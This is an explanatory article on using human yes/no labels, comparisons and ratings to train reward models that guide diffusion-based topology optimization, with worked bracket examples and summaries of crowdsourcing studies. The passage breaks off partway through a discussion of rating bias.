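# Comparisons, ratings and yes/no labels as feedback for reward models in generative design

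## What is generative design, and how can human feedback steer it?

In generative design, a computer program produces many candidate designs that meet stated requirements. For a load-bearing part, the requirements include the forces it must carry, where it is held in place, and how much material it may use. An engineer then picks one of the designs, adjusts it, or changes the requirements and runs the program again. Most professional design packages now include such tools.

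Some newer systems also learn from people. Designers judge a sample of the program's output, and a small neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Its score then steers the program as it produces more designs. Designers can accept or reject a single design, say which of two is better, or give a design a rating. The type of feedback affects how much work the judging takes and what the reward model can learn from it.

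### Topology optimization

An engineer might need a flat steel bracket that attaches to a wall with two bolts and carries a weight at its outer end. The engineer draws the rectangle the bracket must fit inside and allows steel to fill 40 percent of it. Topology optimization means deciding where in that rectangle to place the steel so that the bracket is stiff for its weight. The loads, supports and material limit together make up a load case.

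A solver divides the rectangle into small cells and gives each cell a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then runs a finite element analysis, a calculation of how far every point of the structure moves under the load. Multiplying the load by the movement of the loaded point gives the compliance, which is low for a stiff bracket. In symbols, the solver looks for densities that

minimize C(ρ) = f·d, subject to K(ρ)d = f and average ρ ≤ V,

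where f is the load, d the displacements, K(ρ) the stiffness of the whole structure and V the permitted share of material, here 0.4.

Half-dense steel does not exist, so the most common method, SIMP (Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization), makes it a bad bargain. Each cell gets the stiffness

E = E_min + ρ^p (E_0 − E_min),

where E_0 is the stiffness of solid material and E_min that of empty space. With the usual exponent p = 3, a cell at density 0.5 uses half the material but supplies only an eighth of the stiffness, and the solver drifts towards cells that are either full or empty. A full run takes 200 to 500 rounds of analysis and adjustment, according to Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025), in *Optimize Any Topology*, and the solver must start again for every new load case. That cost is the main reason for training neural networks to propose the answer directly.

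A network's proposal can have good computed stiffness and still be useless. One reason is that solvers give empty cells a tiny stiffness, E_min, because the equations would have no unique solution if those cells had none. *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (2020), a widely used program, sets the stiffness of solid material to 1 and that of "void" to 0.000000001. Suppose a design has a small island of steel inside one of its holes, joined to nothing. The solver treats the hole as if it were filled with an extremely soft material, so it returns an ordinary compliance value. The island carries almost no load, and deleting it would hardly change the result. But a bracket with an unattached piece of steel suspended in a hole can't be made.

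Compliance sometimes exposes a member that stops short of its support, but not dependably. If the second bolt still holds the bracket, the computed loss of stiffness may be modest, and half-dense cells can hide the gap. *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation* (2022) includes an intact structure and a version with a partial break. With intermediate densities left in, the break raised compliance from 90.04 to 101.63, or 12.9 percent. With every cell forced to full or empty, the same kind of break tripled compliance, from 66.16 to 199.46.

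People can miss structural flaws when they judge a design by eye. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues show a generated design that looks almost the same as the solver's answer but performs very badly, because the network put material slightly off the supports. A person glancing at it could well approve it. Human judgement can therefore supplement the stiffness calculation but not replace it.

### Diffusion models

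A diffusion model generates a design by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the form that later work on topology adopted. This form has a forward process, which needs no learning, and a reverse process, which a neural network learns.

The forward process takes a finished design x_0, treated as an image, and spoils it gradually. At step t it shrinks the image a little and adds a little random noise ε_t:

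x_t = √(1−β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε_t.

The number β_t is the variance of the added noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let β_t grow from 0.0001 to 0.02. There is also a shortcut from the clean design to any step. Writing ᾱ_t for the product of all the factors (1−β) up to step t,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε.

On that schedule, √ᾱ_t falls to about 0.006 by the last step, leaving effectively pure noise. Training picks a design, a step t and some noise at random, then mixes the design and noise by this formula. The network predicts the noise from the mixture as ε_θ(x_t, t), and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of this prediction.

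To generate a design, the program starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. At each one it uses the predicted noise to calculate the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image:

μ_t = (1/√(1−β_t)) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)).

It then adds a small amount of fresh noise around that mean and continues to the next step. For topology optimization, the network also receives the load case as input, so that the generated design suits the given loads and supports.

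### Guidance

Because a design takes shape over many small steps, a second network can influence it on the way. Guidance means adding the gradient of a score to each denoising step, and it leaves the generator itself untouched. The general rule is

new mean = old mean + strength × variance × gradient of the log score,

or μ′_t = μ_t + s · Σ_t · ∇ log R(x_t, t), where R is the score that the second network gives to the half-finished design. The gradient has one entry for every cell, and each entry is the rate at which the log score would rise if that cell became denser. Suppose that the old mean for one cell is 0.40, the variance 0.01, the gradient 5 and the guidance strength 2. The new mean is 0.40 + 2 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.50, so guidance has moved the cell a little closer to solid.

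Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, derived the rule for a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image belongs to a given class. They multiplied the generator's probability for the next image by the classifier's probability, and approximated the logarithm of the classifier's probability by a straight line near the mean, which is fairly accurate only when steps are small. The product is a bell curve with the same variance as the generator's, but its centre is shifted by the variance times that line's slope (the gradient). Using a strength s above 1 has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, which exaggerates the relative differences between the probabilities it gives to different images.

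The right strength has to be found by experiment. In Dhariwal and Nichol's tests on photographs, a strength of 1 produced images that the classifier gave about a 50 percent chance of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like that class to a human eye. Raising the strength brought the classifier's figure close to 100 percent. Between strengths 1 and 10, precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. An engineer who wants a range of candidates to choose from has reason to care about the drop in recall, although these results come from photographs and the same numbers shouldn't be expected for brackets.

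### TopoDiff and its successors

Mazé and Ahmed (2023), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization*, brought these pieces together in a system called TopoDiff. They trained a diffusion model on 30,000 solved load cases, each a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and guided it with two automatic predictors. The first estimates compliance. The second estimates the probability that a design has no floating material, which is their term for loose islands. Each denoising step moves the mean away from high compliance and towards connected designs:

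μ′ = μ − λ_c · Σ · ∇c(x_t) + λ_fm · Σ · ∇ log p(x_t),

where c is the predicted compliance, p the predicted probability of no floating material, and the two λ's are guidance strengths.

Both predictors have to evaluate half-finished designs, which is hard. The floating-material predictor was right 98.8 percent of the time on designs with little noise but only 54.6 percent on the noisiest, barely better than chance. Mazé and Ahmed therefore switched each predictor on only after the noise had dropped below a set level.

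TopoDiff left floating material in 5.5 percent of its designs for support arrangements in the training data, compared with 46.8 percent for TopologyGAN, an earlier kind of generator. Guidance accounted for only a small part of this improvement, since the same diffusion model without it left floating material in 6.6 percent. On five support arrangements missing from the training data, guidance lowered the average excess compliance over the solver's designs from 22.1 to 18.4 percent but barely changed the median, so it seems to have helped mainly by preventing some of the worst designs. Mazé and Ahmed also checked for material under every load, but they did not separately check that a design touched its supports.

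Generators have since become far more general, but they still fail often. In *OAT3D*, Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues (2026) trained a three-dimensional model on 501,865 optimized structures. On a single attempt, 42.4 percent of its designs failed because the analysis broke down, compliance was more than double the solver's, or the design used far too much material. Keeping the better of two attempts and running 15 further steps of conventional optimization on it reduced the failure rate to 3.35 percent. They also used guidance to request more or fewer joints in a structure, without retraining the generator.

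All of those checks are calculations, and an engineer who can calculate whether a design meets a requirement has little need for human labels on it. People are useful for catching problems that the engineer can't express as calculations, such as a member too thin to trust, a shape that is awkward to make, or a look that the customer will not accept. They can give this feedback in words. In *TO-Agents* (2026), a designer describes what is wrong with the appearance of a phone stand, and an AI agent that can read images changes the optimizer's settings in response. A reward model instead turns many small judgements into a score whose gradient can guide a diffusion model. In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) did this for TopoDiff with yes/no labels, adapting a 2023 method for images, and named comparisons and ratings as possible next steps.

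### Three forms of feedback

A yes/no label is a binary judgement of one design, such as valid or invalid. A rating is a number given to one design on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100. A comparison is a judgement of which of two designs is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback partly by how many items the judge looks at. Someone who judges a single item has to remember a standard and apply it consistently. Someone who compares two items can judge them against each other, but the items have to be comparable, and a bracket for a light load may not be comparable with one for a heavy load. Some researchers also let judges answer that two items are equally good or that they cannot be compared.

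To relate the three forms, it helps to assume that each design has a utility u, an unobserved number that stands for how good a judge finds it. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns utilities into the probability that design A wins a comparison with design B:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

If two designs have equal utility, a judge has a probability of one half of choosing either. As the gap in utility widens, the probability of choosing the better design approaches 1. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every utility would not change these probabilities. The model also accounts for inconsistency, since a judge will sometimes choose the worse design, most often when the two are close in utility.

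The same curve can describe yes/no labels if a judge is equally likely to accept or reject a design with utility 0. Then P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), as if the judge were comparing the design with an imaginary, barely acceptable one.

From here on, the example is three brackets for one load case. Their utilities are invented, and the probabilities follow from the two formulas.

| Bracket | Description | Utility | Chance of "yes" |
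|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound, with sturdy members throughout | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | Sound, but with one rather thin member | 1 | 0.73 |
| C | One arm stops short of its bolt | −2 | 0.12 |

In comparisons, A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.95, and A beats C with probability 0.98. The probability that B is accepted is also 0.73, because B lies one unit above the threshold of acceptance and A lies one unit above B.

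Ratings need a further assumption, because neither formula determines whether a judge who finds bracket A good will write 75 or 95, or whether a second judge with the same opinion will write the same number. But a rating is the only one of the three in which the judge says directly how good a design is. An engineer setting up a reward model has limited time from designers, and so has to choose which kind of judgement to ask them for.

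## What do yes/no labels achieve, and what do they leave out?

The main evidence for yes/no labels comes from two studies. In one, a few minutes of labelling removed most of the unwanted features from generated images. In the other, Kim, Park and Kim applied the method to structures generated by TopoDiff and got smaller gains.

### Censoring images

A diffusion model may produce good images most of the time and bad ones now and then. Its user has no need to teach it anything new and only has to keep the bad images out. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, called this task censoring. A person looks at a batch of generated images and marks each one good or bad, and a small reward model learns r(x), the probability that the person would accept image x. If p(x) is the probability that the unguided generator produces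 x, the censored generator should follow

p_censor(x) ∝ p(x) · r(x),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a generator produces brackets A, B and C equally often. Their chances of a "yes" are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12, so after censoring they make up 51, 42 and 7 percent of the output. Raising each chance r to a power s greater than 1 makes the censoring stricter. With s = 2, the shares become 59, 40 and 1 percent, and bracket C, which has a detached arm, almost disappears.

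The power s is the guidance strength. The program applies it through Dhariwal and Nichol's rule, but uses a person's approval where they used an image class.

The person labels finished images, but the reward model has to guide half-finished ones. For handwritten digits, Yoon and colleagues added noise to the labelled images and trained the reward model on the noisy copies with the same labels. For more complex images, they used the generator's noise prediction to estimate what the finished image would look like:

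x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

This is the shortcut formula for adding noise, solved for the clean image. The reward model scores the estimate x̂_0, and the program calculates how changing x_t would change that score. Because the reward model no longer has to handle noisy images, it can start from an image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs. Yoon and colleagues found this pretraining essential for the harder tasks.

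They tried the method on five unwanted features, and it removed about nine-tenths or more of the bad images each time.

| Unwanted feature | Bad images used in training | Labelling time | Bad images before | Bad images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s with a crossbar | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
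| Human faces in pictures of tench, a fish | 30 | up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" pictures of bedrooms | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Stray text in pictures of people | 100 | up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

Reducing the number of crossed sevens took about 100 labels, only 10 of them for bad images. To get more out of so few bad examples, Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models instead of one. Each learned from the same bad images but a different random selection of good ones, and the final score was the product of all five. If four models give an image 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.2, the product is 0.13, so one low score is enough to steer the generator away from that image. With a single reward model, 1.30 percent of the sevens were still crossed, compared with 0.60 percent with five. Adding two techniques that strengthen the guidance reduced this to 0.42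 percent.

The tench needed a different approach, because most of the unguided pictures showed anglers holding up their catch. Yoon and colleagues trained a reward model on 10 good and 10 bad pictures, used it to guide the generator, and then labelled 10 more of each from the guided output for the next round. Faces appeared in 17.8 percent of the pictures after one round, 7.5 percent after two and 2.2 percent after three. When they instead took all 30 good and 30 bad pictures from the unguided generator, 6.8 percent of the results had faces. Labels were evidently more useful when they covered the mistakes the guided generator was still making.

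A simpler way to use the same labels would be to generate images without guidance and discard those with low scores. For tench images, with the reward model from round one, 32.0 percent of the images that passed this filter still contained faces, compared with 17.8 percent of those generated with guidance. The filter also discarded more than 70 percent of the generated images.

These results come from favourable conditions. Yoon and colleagues did the labelling themselves, and they chose features that leave little room for disagreement. For the bedrooms, they wrote down in advance which kinds of image counted as broken. The labelling times also exclude testing, which took thousands of further labels. They measured the share of good images carefully but judged variety only by looking at the output.

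### Censoring structures

Kim, Park and Kim chose two defects that TopoDiff's automatic predictors can miss. The first is a support violation, where the structure is partly or wholly detached from a place that should hold it. The second is floating material, which includes loose islands, as it did for Mazé and Ahmed, but also members that are broken or weakly attached. A person marks each design valid or invalid for one defect at a time, and each defect has its own reward model. The person could give more than 20 labels in under two minutes, and in many cases fewer than 100 were enough.

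The first demonstrations of the method used load cases where TopoDiff had produced visible defects. Guidance reconnected the structures to their supports in every example, and the attachment improved as the guidance strength increased. When a design had both defects, applying the two reward models together at equal strength suppressed both.

Examples chosen for their defects can't show how often a method works, so Kim, Park and Kim also ran 100 randomly selected load cases. For each, they generated three designs with TopoDiff alone, three with guidance, and three after a second round of labelling, in which people judged guided designs. A human evaluator marked all 900 designs.

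Support violations fell from 48.3 percent to 31.3 percent after the first round of labels, and to 28.7 percent after the second. Floating material was much rarer from the start. It rose slightly to 7.3 percent after the first round, then fell to 4.67 percent.

The first round reduced support violations from 145 to 94 out of 300 designs, far more than chance would normally produce. The effect of the second round is much less certain. It reduced support violations from 94 to 86 and floating material from 22 to 14. The drop in support violations is less than 3 percentage points, while the spread that Kim, Park and Kim report is 3.5 points for the first round and 5 for the second. Unlike Yoon and colleagues' tench experiment, this one did not include a version that received the same total number of labels at once, so it is unclear whether labelling the guided designs helped or whether any additional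 labels would have done as well.

Kim, Park and Kim may have limited the gain by averaging the predictions from the two rounds, whereas Yoon and colleagues multiplied the scores of their reward models. Suppose the older model gives a defective design 0.9 and the newer one, trained on that defect, gives it 0.1. The product is 0.09, but the average is 0.5, so the older model's mistake still raises the design's score considerably when the predictions are averaged.

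The evaluator used the same criteria as the training labels, so the failure rates show that more designs met a human standard of validity, but not that the parts were sounder by calculation. If the evaluator knew which version had produced each design, expectations could also have influenced the marks. A program could have independently checked at least part of the result, for example by testing whether solid cells touch each support and whether a continuous path of solid cells joins the supports to the loads.

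Even at face value, the improvement is modest compared with the results for images. Guidance removed about 40 percent of the support violations, but 28.7 percent of the designs still failed, so an engineer would have to inspect every one. The improvement is probably smaller because the defect is harder to learn. A watermark looks much the same in every image of a church, but whether an arm is detached depends on where the supports are, which changes with the load case. The gap may also be only a few cells wide.

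Human labels helped with supports, for which TopoDiff had no separate check. They made little difference to floating material, for which it already had an automatic predictor.

Kim, Park and Kim published a journal version, *A Human-Guided Generative Model Based on Diffusion Processes for Topology Optimization*, in the Journal of Computational Design and Engineering in 2026. In its abstract they no longer call the results preliminary, but the feedback is still binary and concerns the same two defects. The abstract contains no failure rates, so the figures above come from the 2025 version.

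### Ranking designs that pass

Kim, Park and Kim acknowledged in 2025 that binary labels miss degrees of quality and the user's intent, both of which may matter for appearance and trade-offs. They proposed comparisons and ratings as alternatives but tested neither. In Yoon and colleagues' work, the same restriction was part of the task, since censoring "does not aim to improve the 'good' images".

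Brackets A and B show the difficulty. Both are sound, but A is better because one of B's members is rather thin. Suppose an engineer labels each bracket once, and the two judgements are independent. There are four possible results:

| Label for A | Label for B | Probability | Which bracket seems better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.64 | Can't tell |
| Yes | No | 0.24 | A |
| No | Yes | 0.09 | B |
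| No | No | 0.03 | Can't tell |

The two labels therefore differ, and so rank the brackets, only about a third of the time. When they differ, A gets the yes with probability 0.73, the same as its probability of winning a direct comparison. The probabilities match because, under the two formulas in the previous section, the odds of "yes for A, no for B" against "no for A, yes for B" are exp(u_A − u_B), which are also the Bradley–Terry odds of A beating B.

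The problem grows as the designs improve. If A and B had utilities of 5 and 4 instead of 2 and 1, a direct comparison would still favour A with probability 0.73. But an engineer would accept almost every such bracket, and the two labels would differ only 2.4 percent of the time. Successful censoring leads to this situation because it leaves mostly designs well above the acceptance threshold. More yes/no labels then add little information about which designs are best, and the reward model's gradient shrinks too.

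Yes/no labels also leave out how badly a design fails. A bracket with an arm that stops one cell short of its bolt and a bracket with a missing arm are both labeled invalid, although an engineer could quickly repair the first.

The share of yes labels can still rank two passing designs, but only if each design has many labels. Yoon and colleagues defined r(x) as a probability, so it can express degree with any value between 0 and 1. If 100 engineers each labelled both brackets, about 88 would accept A and 73 would accept B, and the difference of 15 points would be nearly three times its standard error of 5.5. With 10 engineers, the standard error would be about 17 points, larger than the difference.

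A reward model can pool yes/no labels across similar designs. If a person labels 20 different brackets with thin members and accepts 15 of them, the model can learn that such a bracket has roughly a 75 percent chance of approval, even though nobody judged the same bracket twice. This requires enough borderline designs in the training set, and a set of fewer than 100 labels may contain only a handful.

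Estimating utility from yes/no labels also requires some inconsistency in the judgments. The formula turns utility into a probability by assuming that a judge sometimes accepts a design and sometimes rejects one like it. If the instructions state that any member thinner than three cells is a failure, and everyone follows them, all the labels for B will agree and its yes-rate will be 0 or 100 percent. Yoon and colleagues wrote a protocol for their bedrooms because clear instructions make yes/no labels more reliable. But clear instructions also remove the variation that would show how close a design is to the line between yes and no.

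A yes-rate can also mislead when judges disagree. Bracket B's 73 percent might mean that every engineer has slight doubts about the thin member, or that about a quarter of them work on parts that vibrate and would never accept it, while the rest see no problem. A single score doesn't distinguish between these cases, although in the second the engineers want different brackets.

A yes/no label also doesn't show where a design fails. An engineer who rejects bracket C has seen where the arm stops short, but the reward model receives only the label "invalid" and has to infer from other examples which cells were responsible. *DiffDoctor* (2025) addresses this problem for generated images by training a detector to mark the flawed areas, then using its feedback on each pixel to retrain the generator. Switching to comparisons or ratings of whole designs would not solve the problem, because they don't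 show where the flaws are either.

### Hard constraints

Yes/no labels suit hard constraints, where degrees of quality hardly matter. A bracket whose arm doesn't reach the bolt, for example, can't go into production. A yes/no label records whether a design meets such a requirement, but a comparison does not. Suppose every bracket in a batch has this defect, and a judge has to choose the better of each pair. The Bradley–Terry model will fit those choices just as well as if all the brackets were excellent, because it depends only on differences in utility. An engineer could train a reward model on thousands of such comparisons without learning whether any of the designs was usable, which yes/no labels would show.

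Censoring with a clear yes or no also preserves variety. If r(x) is 1 for every sound design and 0 for every unsound one, the product p(x) · r(x) removes the unsound designs and leaves the others in their original proportions. An engineer who wants a range of valid candidates therefore benefits, at least in principle, from labels that don't rank one sound design above another. In practice a reward model is never so exact, and Kim, Park and Kim warn that combining gradients for several defects can make the output less varied.

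A constraint clear enough to judge with a yes or no is often clear enough to calculate, which weakens this defence. *HPG-Diff* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with floating material by adding a connectivity constraint with a computable gradient. Floating material remained in 2.90 percent of designs for conditions like those in the training data and in 2.44 percent for unfamiliar ones. Both rates are lower than the 4.67 percent that Kim, Park and Kim reached with human labels, though the comparison is rough because the load cases differ and their figure also includes weakly attached members. For floating material, at least, there seems to be little reason to spend an engineer's time on labels.

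Human yes/no labels make more sense for requirements that people can recognise but can't easily turn into a rule. Kim, Park and Kim give weakly attached members as an example, because small irregularities in the geometry make them hard to detect automatically. The closest case in the image experiments is the broken bedrooms, whose faults are obvious to people but hard for a program to find. That task needed the most labels of the five, about 900, but labelling still took only 15 minutes.

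Other kinds of judgement can also reduce defects. Kas (2026), in *We Still See Broken Limbs*, trained scoring networks to predict human preferences about the anatomy of generated people. Kas used the scores both to retrain the generator and to pick the best of several images, and severe anatomical errors fell to 4.1 percent. Because the generator itself changed, this doesn't test guidance, but it suggests that a score can reduce outright failures without learning from a yes/no label for each one. An engineer using such a score for brackets would still need to set a minimum acceptable score, and could do so directly by labelling some borderline designs yes or no.

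## Are people quicker and more accurate when they compare than when they rate?

An engineer who wants to rank the sound designs as well as remove the bad ones can ask people for comparisons or ratings. The usual argument for comparisons is that people make them more consistently and quickly than ratings. The evidence mostly supports the claim about consistency, though the size of the advantage varies greatly between tasks. The evidence on speed is mixed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from crowdsourcing and judgements of art, not engineering.

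### Problems with rating scales

Suppose a strict engineer rates bracket A 70 out of 100 and bracket B 60, while a generous colleague rates them 95 and 85. Both agree that A is better. But if the strict engineer rates only A and the generous one rates only B, the reward model receives 70 for the better bracket and 85 for the worse. A comparison avoids this problem because each engineer sees both brackets.

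Experts differ in how they use a rating scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to rate paintings from 1 to 5, after showing them reference paintings for each score. The strictest specialist gave an average of 2.30 and the most generous 3.65. One used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, for 10 percent of answers and another for 81 percent. Part of this spread may come from the paintings, since each panel of five specialists judged a different set, but the range is wide for people with the same training and instructions.

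If every engineer rates many similar designs, a program can correct for strictness by subtracting each engineer's average. A rater's bias can also change over time, as Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, and this drift is harder to correct. For example, a bracket may get a higher score after ten poor ones than after ten good ones. In each comparison, the engineer can use the second design as a fresh baseline.

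### Seven crowdsourced tasks

Shah and colleagues tested rating and comparing on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the seven tasks had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to rate or compare. Those rating gave a number for each item, such as a person's age, while those comparing saw the same items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. Everyone received 20 cents per task.

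Shah and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons so that they could measure error the same way in both versions. If a worker guessed 40 for one photograph and 35 for the next, that counted as choosing the first person as older. A tie counted as half an error. For the five tasks with known answers, the error is the share of pairs that workers put in the wrong order. The other two tasks, on advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answer, so their error is the share of answers that disagreed with one another.

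*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) revised several of the figures. The table gives the revised errors and median times, along with the number of items reported in the 2014 paper.

| Task | Items | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Time to compare | Time to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
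| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 10 | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than rating in six of the seven tasks. In the 2014 figures, it produced fewer errors in all seven, including the taglines, where the error was 29 percent for comparisons and 31 percent for ratings. The revision also reduced the rating error for city distances from 46 percent to 20 percent, which shrank what had been the largest advantage for comparisons. There is still a clear gap for the circles and piano notes, but some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. For example, if about 50 workers each compared five pairs of photographs, the 4-point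 difference in the age task would have a standard error of about 3 points.

The times are harder to interpret because they cover the whole task. Rating ten photographs requires ten answers, but comparing them in separate pairs requires only five. Shah and colleagues don't report how many comparisons each task contained, so dividing the times by the number of items would be misleading.

Other details in the 2014 paper allow a rough estimate of the time per answer in two tasks. In the age task, the pairs did not link all ten photographs together. If each photograph appeared in just one pair, workers spent about 6.2 seconds on a comparison, only slightly less than the 7.0 seconds they spent on a rating. The pairs of piano notes did link all ten notes, which takes at least nine comparisons. If all the workers heard the same pairs, they spent at most 7.3 seconds on a comparison, against 13.4 seconds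 on a rating. So comparing was probably quicker for the notes, but for the photographs workers may have saved most of the time by giving fewer answers.

### Why converted ratings do worse

Ratings can be less informative than comparisons, even though a pair of ratings shows both which item a worker prefers and by how much. This is possible because people who rate and people who compare produce different sets of data, each with its own errors. Under the data processing inequality, a rule in information theory, processing a set of data cannot add information to it. A comparison derived from two ratings therefore contains no more information than the ratings, but the rule doesn't apply to comparisons collected separately.

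Shah and colleagues suggest that people compare two items directly rather than scoring each one and subtracting. Someone looking at two circles can see which is bigger without estimating what fraction of its box either one fills. Estimating both fractions allows two separate mistakes, and both affect the difference. If the errors in the two ratings are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the error in their difference has standard deviation √2·σ, about 1.4 times as large.

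The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that Shah et al. draw in the 2016 journal version, that the noise in a comparison is less than √2 times the noise in a rating. A comparison could be noisier than a single rating and still be less noisy than the difference between two ratings.

Differences between strict and generous raters can't explain the result, because both ratings in each converted pair came from the same worker. A worker who overestimates every age by ten years will still put the photographs in the right order. The errors in the table come from inconsistency within each worker's answers. If an engineer pooled scores from different workers, the differences between them would add more errors.

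Shah and colleagues also tested pooled answers on three tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each version and estimated a value for every item, this time using the ratings as numbers. They then compared the order of the estimates with the true order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Comparisons gave the better order in all three tasks, with 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.55 against 0.09 for distances. Comparisons also had a smaller squared error than ratings for notes and distances, but ratings had a very slightly smaller one for spelling (0.350 against 0.358).

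The ranking score of 0.09 for distances is somewhat suspect. It fits the original error rate of 46 percent, which is close to guessing, but Shah and colleagues revised that rate and left the ranking score unchanged. People who order four pairs out of five correctly, as the revised rate implies, should produce a much better ranking. A few wild guesses could have distorted the averages, but the result is weak evidence either way.

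### When less noise outweighs less detail

Shah and colleagues worked out how the detail lost in a comparison trades off against its lower noise. Suppose an engineer collects n ratings of d designs, an equal number for each. Every design gets n/d ratings, and averaging them leaves a squared error per design of

error (ratings) = σ_r² · d/n,

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. For n comparisons spread evenly over all the pairs, with noise σ_c in each, they proved that the best possible method has a worst-case error between two limits:

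L · σ_c² · d/n ≤ error (comparisons) ≤ U · σ_c² · d/n.

L and U depend on how far apart the designs' utilities can be, relative to the noise, but not on d or n. The analysis assumes that the noise is normally distributed, which gives nearly the same win probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model.

Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n. With twice as many designs, an engineer needs twice as many judgements to keep the same accuracy, whichever form they take. If comparisons are the better choice for 20 brackets, they are also the better choice for 2,000, provided that the noise stays the same and there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply. The choice depends on how noisy each form of judgement is. (Which pairs to compare also affects the error, and so the cost.)

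The theorem's limits on the true error are too far apart to determine how much less noisy comparisons have to be. The limits are L = 0.0008κ and U = 5/κ², where κ = Φ(2B/σ_c) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_c)), Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and no utility is more than B from the average. If B equals σ_c, then κ is about 0.022, L is about 0.00002 and U is about 10,000, so the upper limit is more than 500 million times the lower one. Lee and Courtade have since improved the lower limit in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a small sample of each kind of feedback on items whose true values are known, estimating the noise, and then choosing.

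### A break-even calculation

For a single pair of designs, the Bradley–Terry model gives a usable answer. Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity, here the difference in utility between two brackets. Its reciprocal is roughly the variance of an estimate based on that observation alone, or on many like it after dividing by their number. If the better bracket wins with probability p, one comparison carries

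information (comparison) = p(1 − p).

For two equally good brackets, p is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. Now suppose the engineer rates each bracket once, with noise of standard deviation σ measured in units of utility. The difference between the ratings has variance 2σ², so

information (two ratings) = 1/(2σ²).

The ratings and the comparison give equal information about the difference when σ² is 2, or σ is about 1.41. If the ratings are less noisy than that, they give more information than the comparison. On a 0 to 100 scale where one unit of utility equals 10 points, a σ of 1.41 means that repeated ratings of the same bracket would vary with a standard deviation of about 14 points.

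Uneven pairs shift the balance towards ratings. The table uses brackets A, B and C, with utilities of 2, 1 and −2.

| Pair | Chance that the better one wins | Information in one comparison | Rating noise at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal brackets | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| A and B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.59 |
| A and C | 0.98 | 0.018 | 5.3 |

Nearly everyone will choose A over C, so another comparison adds little to an estimate of how far apart they are. Even quite noisy ratings add more.

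These figures also show why error rates like those in the seven tasks can make ratings look worse than they are. At the break-even noise of 1.59, ratings would put A above B 67 percent of the time, while a direct comparison would do so 73 percent of the time. The two are still equally informative, because ratings also indicate the size of the gap, which is lost when they are converted to an order. An advantage of a few percentage points for comparisons, as in the age or search tasks, therefore doesn't prove that comparisons are more informative.

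The break-even noise also depends on how long comparisons and ratings take. It is 1.41 when a comparison takes as long as rating both brackets. If a comparison takes only as long as rating one, the engineer can make two comparisons in the time needed for two ratings, and the break-even noise for an even pair falls to 1. In general, the square of the break-even noise equals the time for a comparison divided by the time for a rating.

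All of this assumes that the noise is random and that everyone uses the scale the same way. Averaging more ratings reduces random noise, but not a bias they all share.

### Bias in ratings and in comparisons

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of such a bias in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. In a contextual bandit problem, a program must choose one of several options in each situation, such as one of several brackets for each load case. The program learns from a fixed set of human judgements, and Ji and colleagues measured how far the value of its choices falls short of the best possible.

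In an older model of rating, bias is a fixed amount added to each item's true value. If people overrate bracket B enough, its average rating exceeds that of the better bracket, A, and collecting more ratings won't correct the order. Ji and colleagues considered this too pessimistic and assumed instead that bias stretches or squeezes the scale but leaves the average ratings in the right order.

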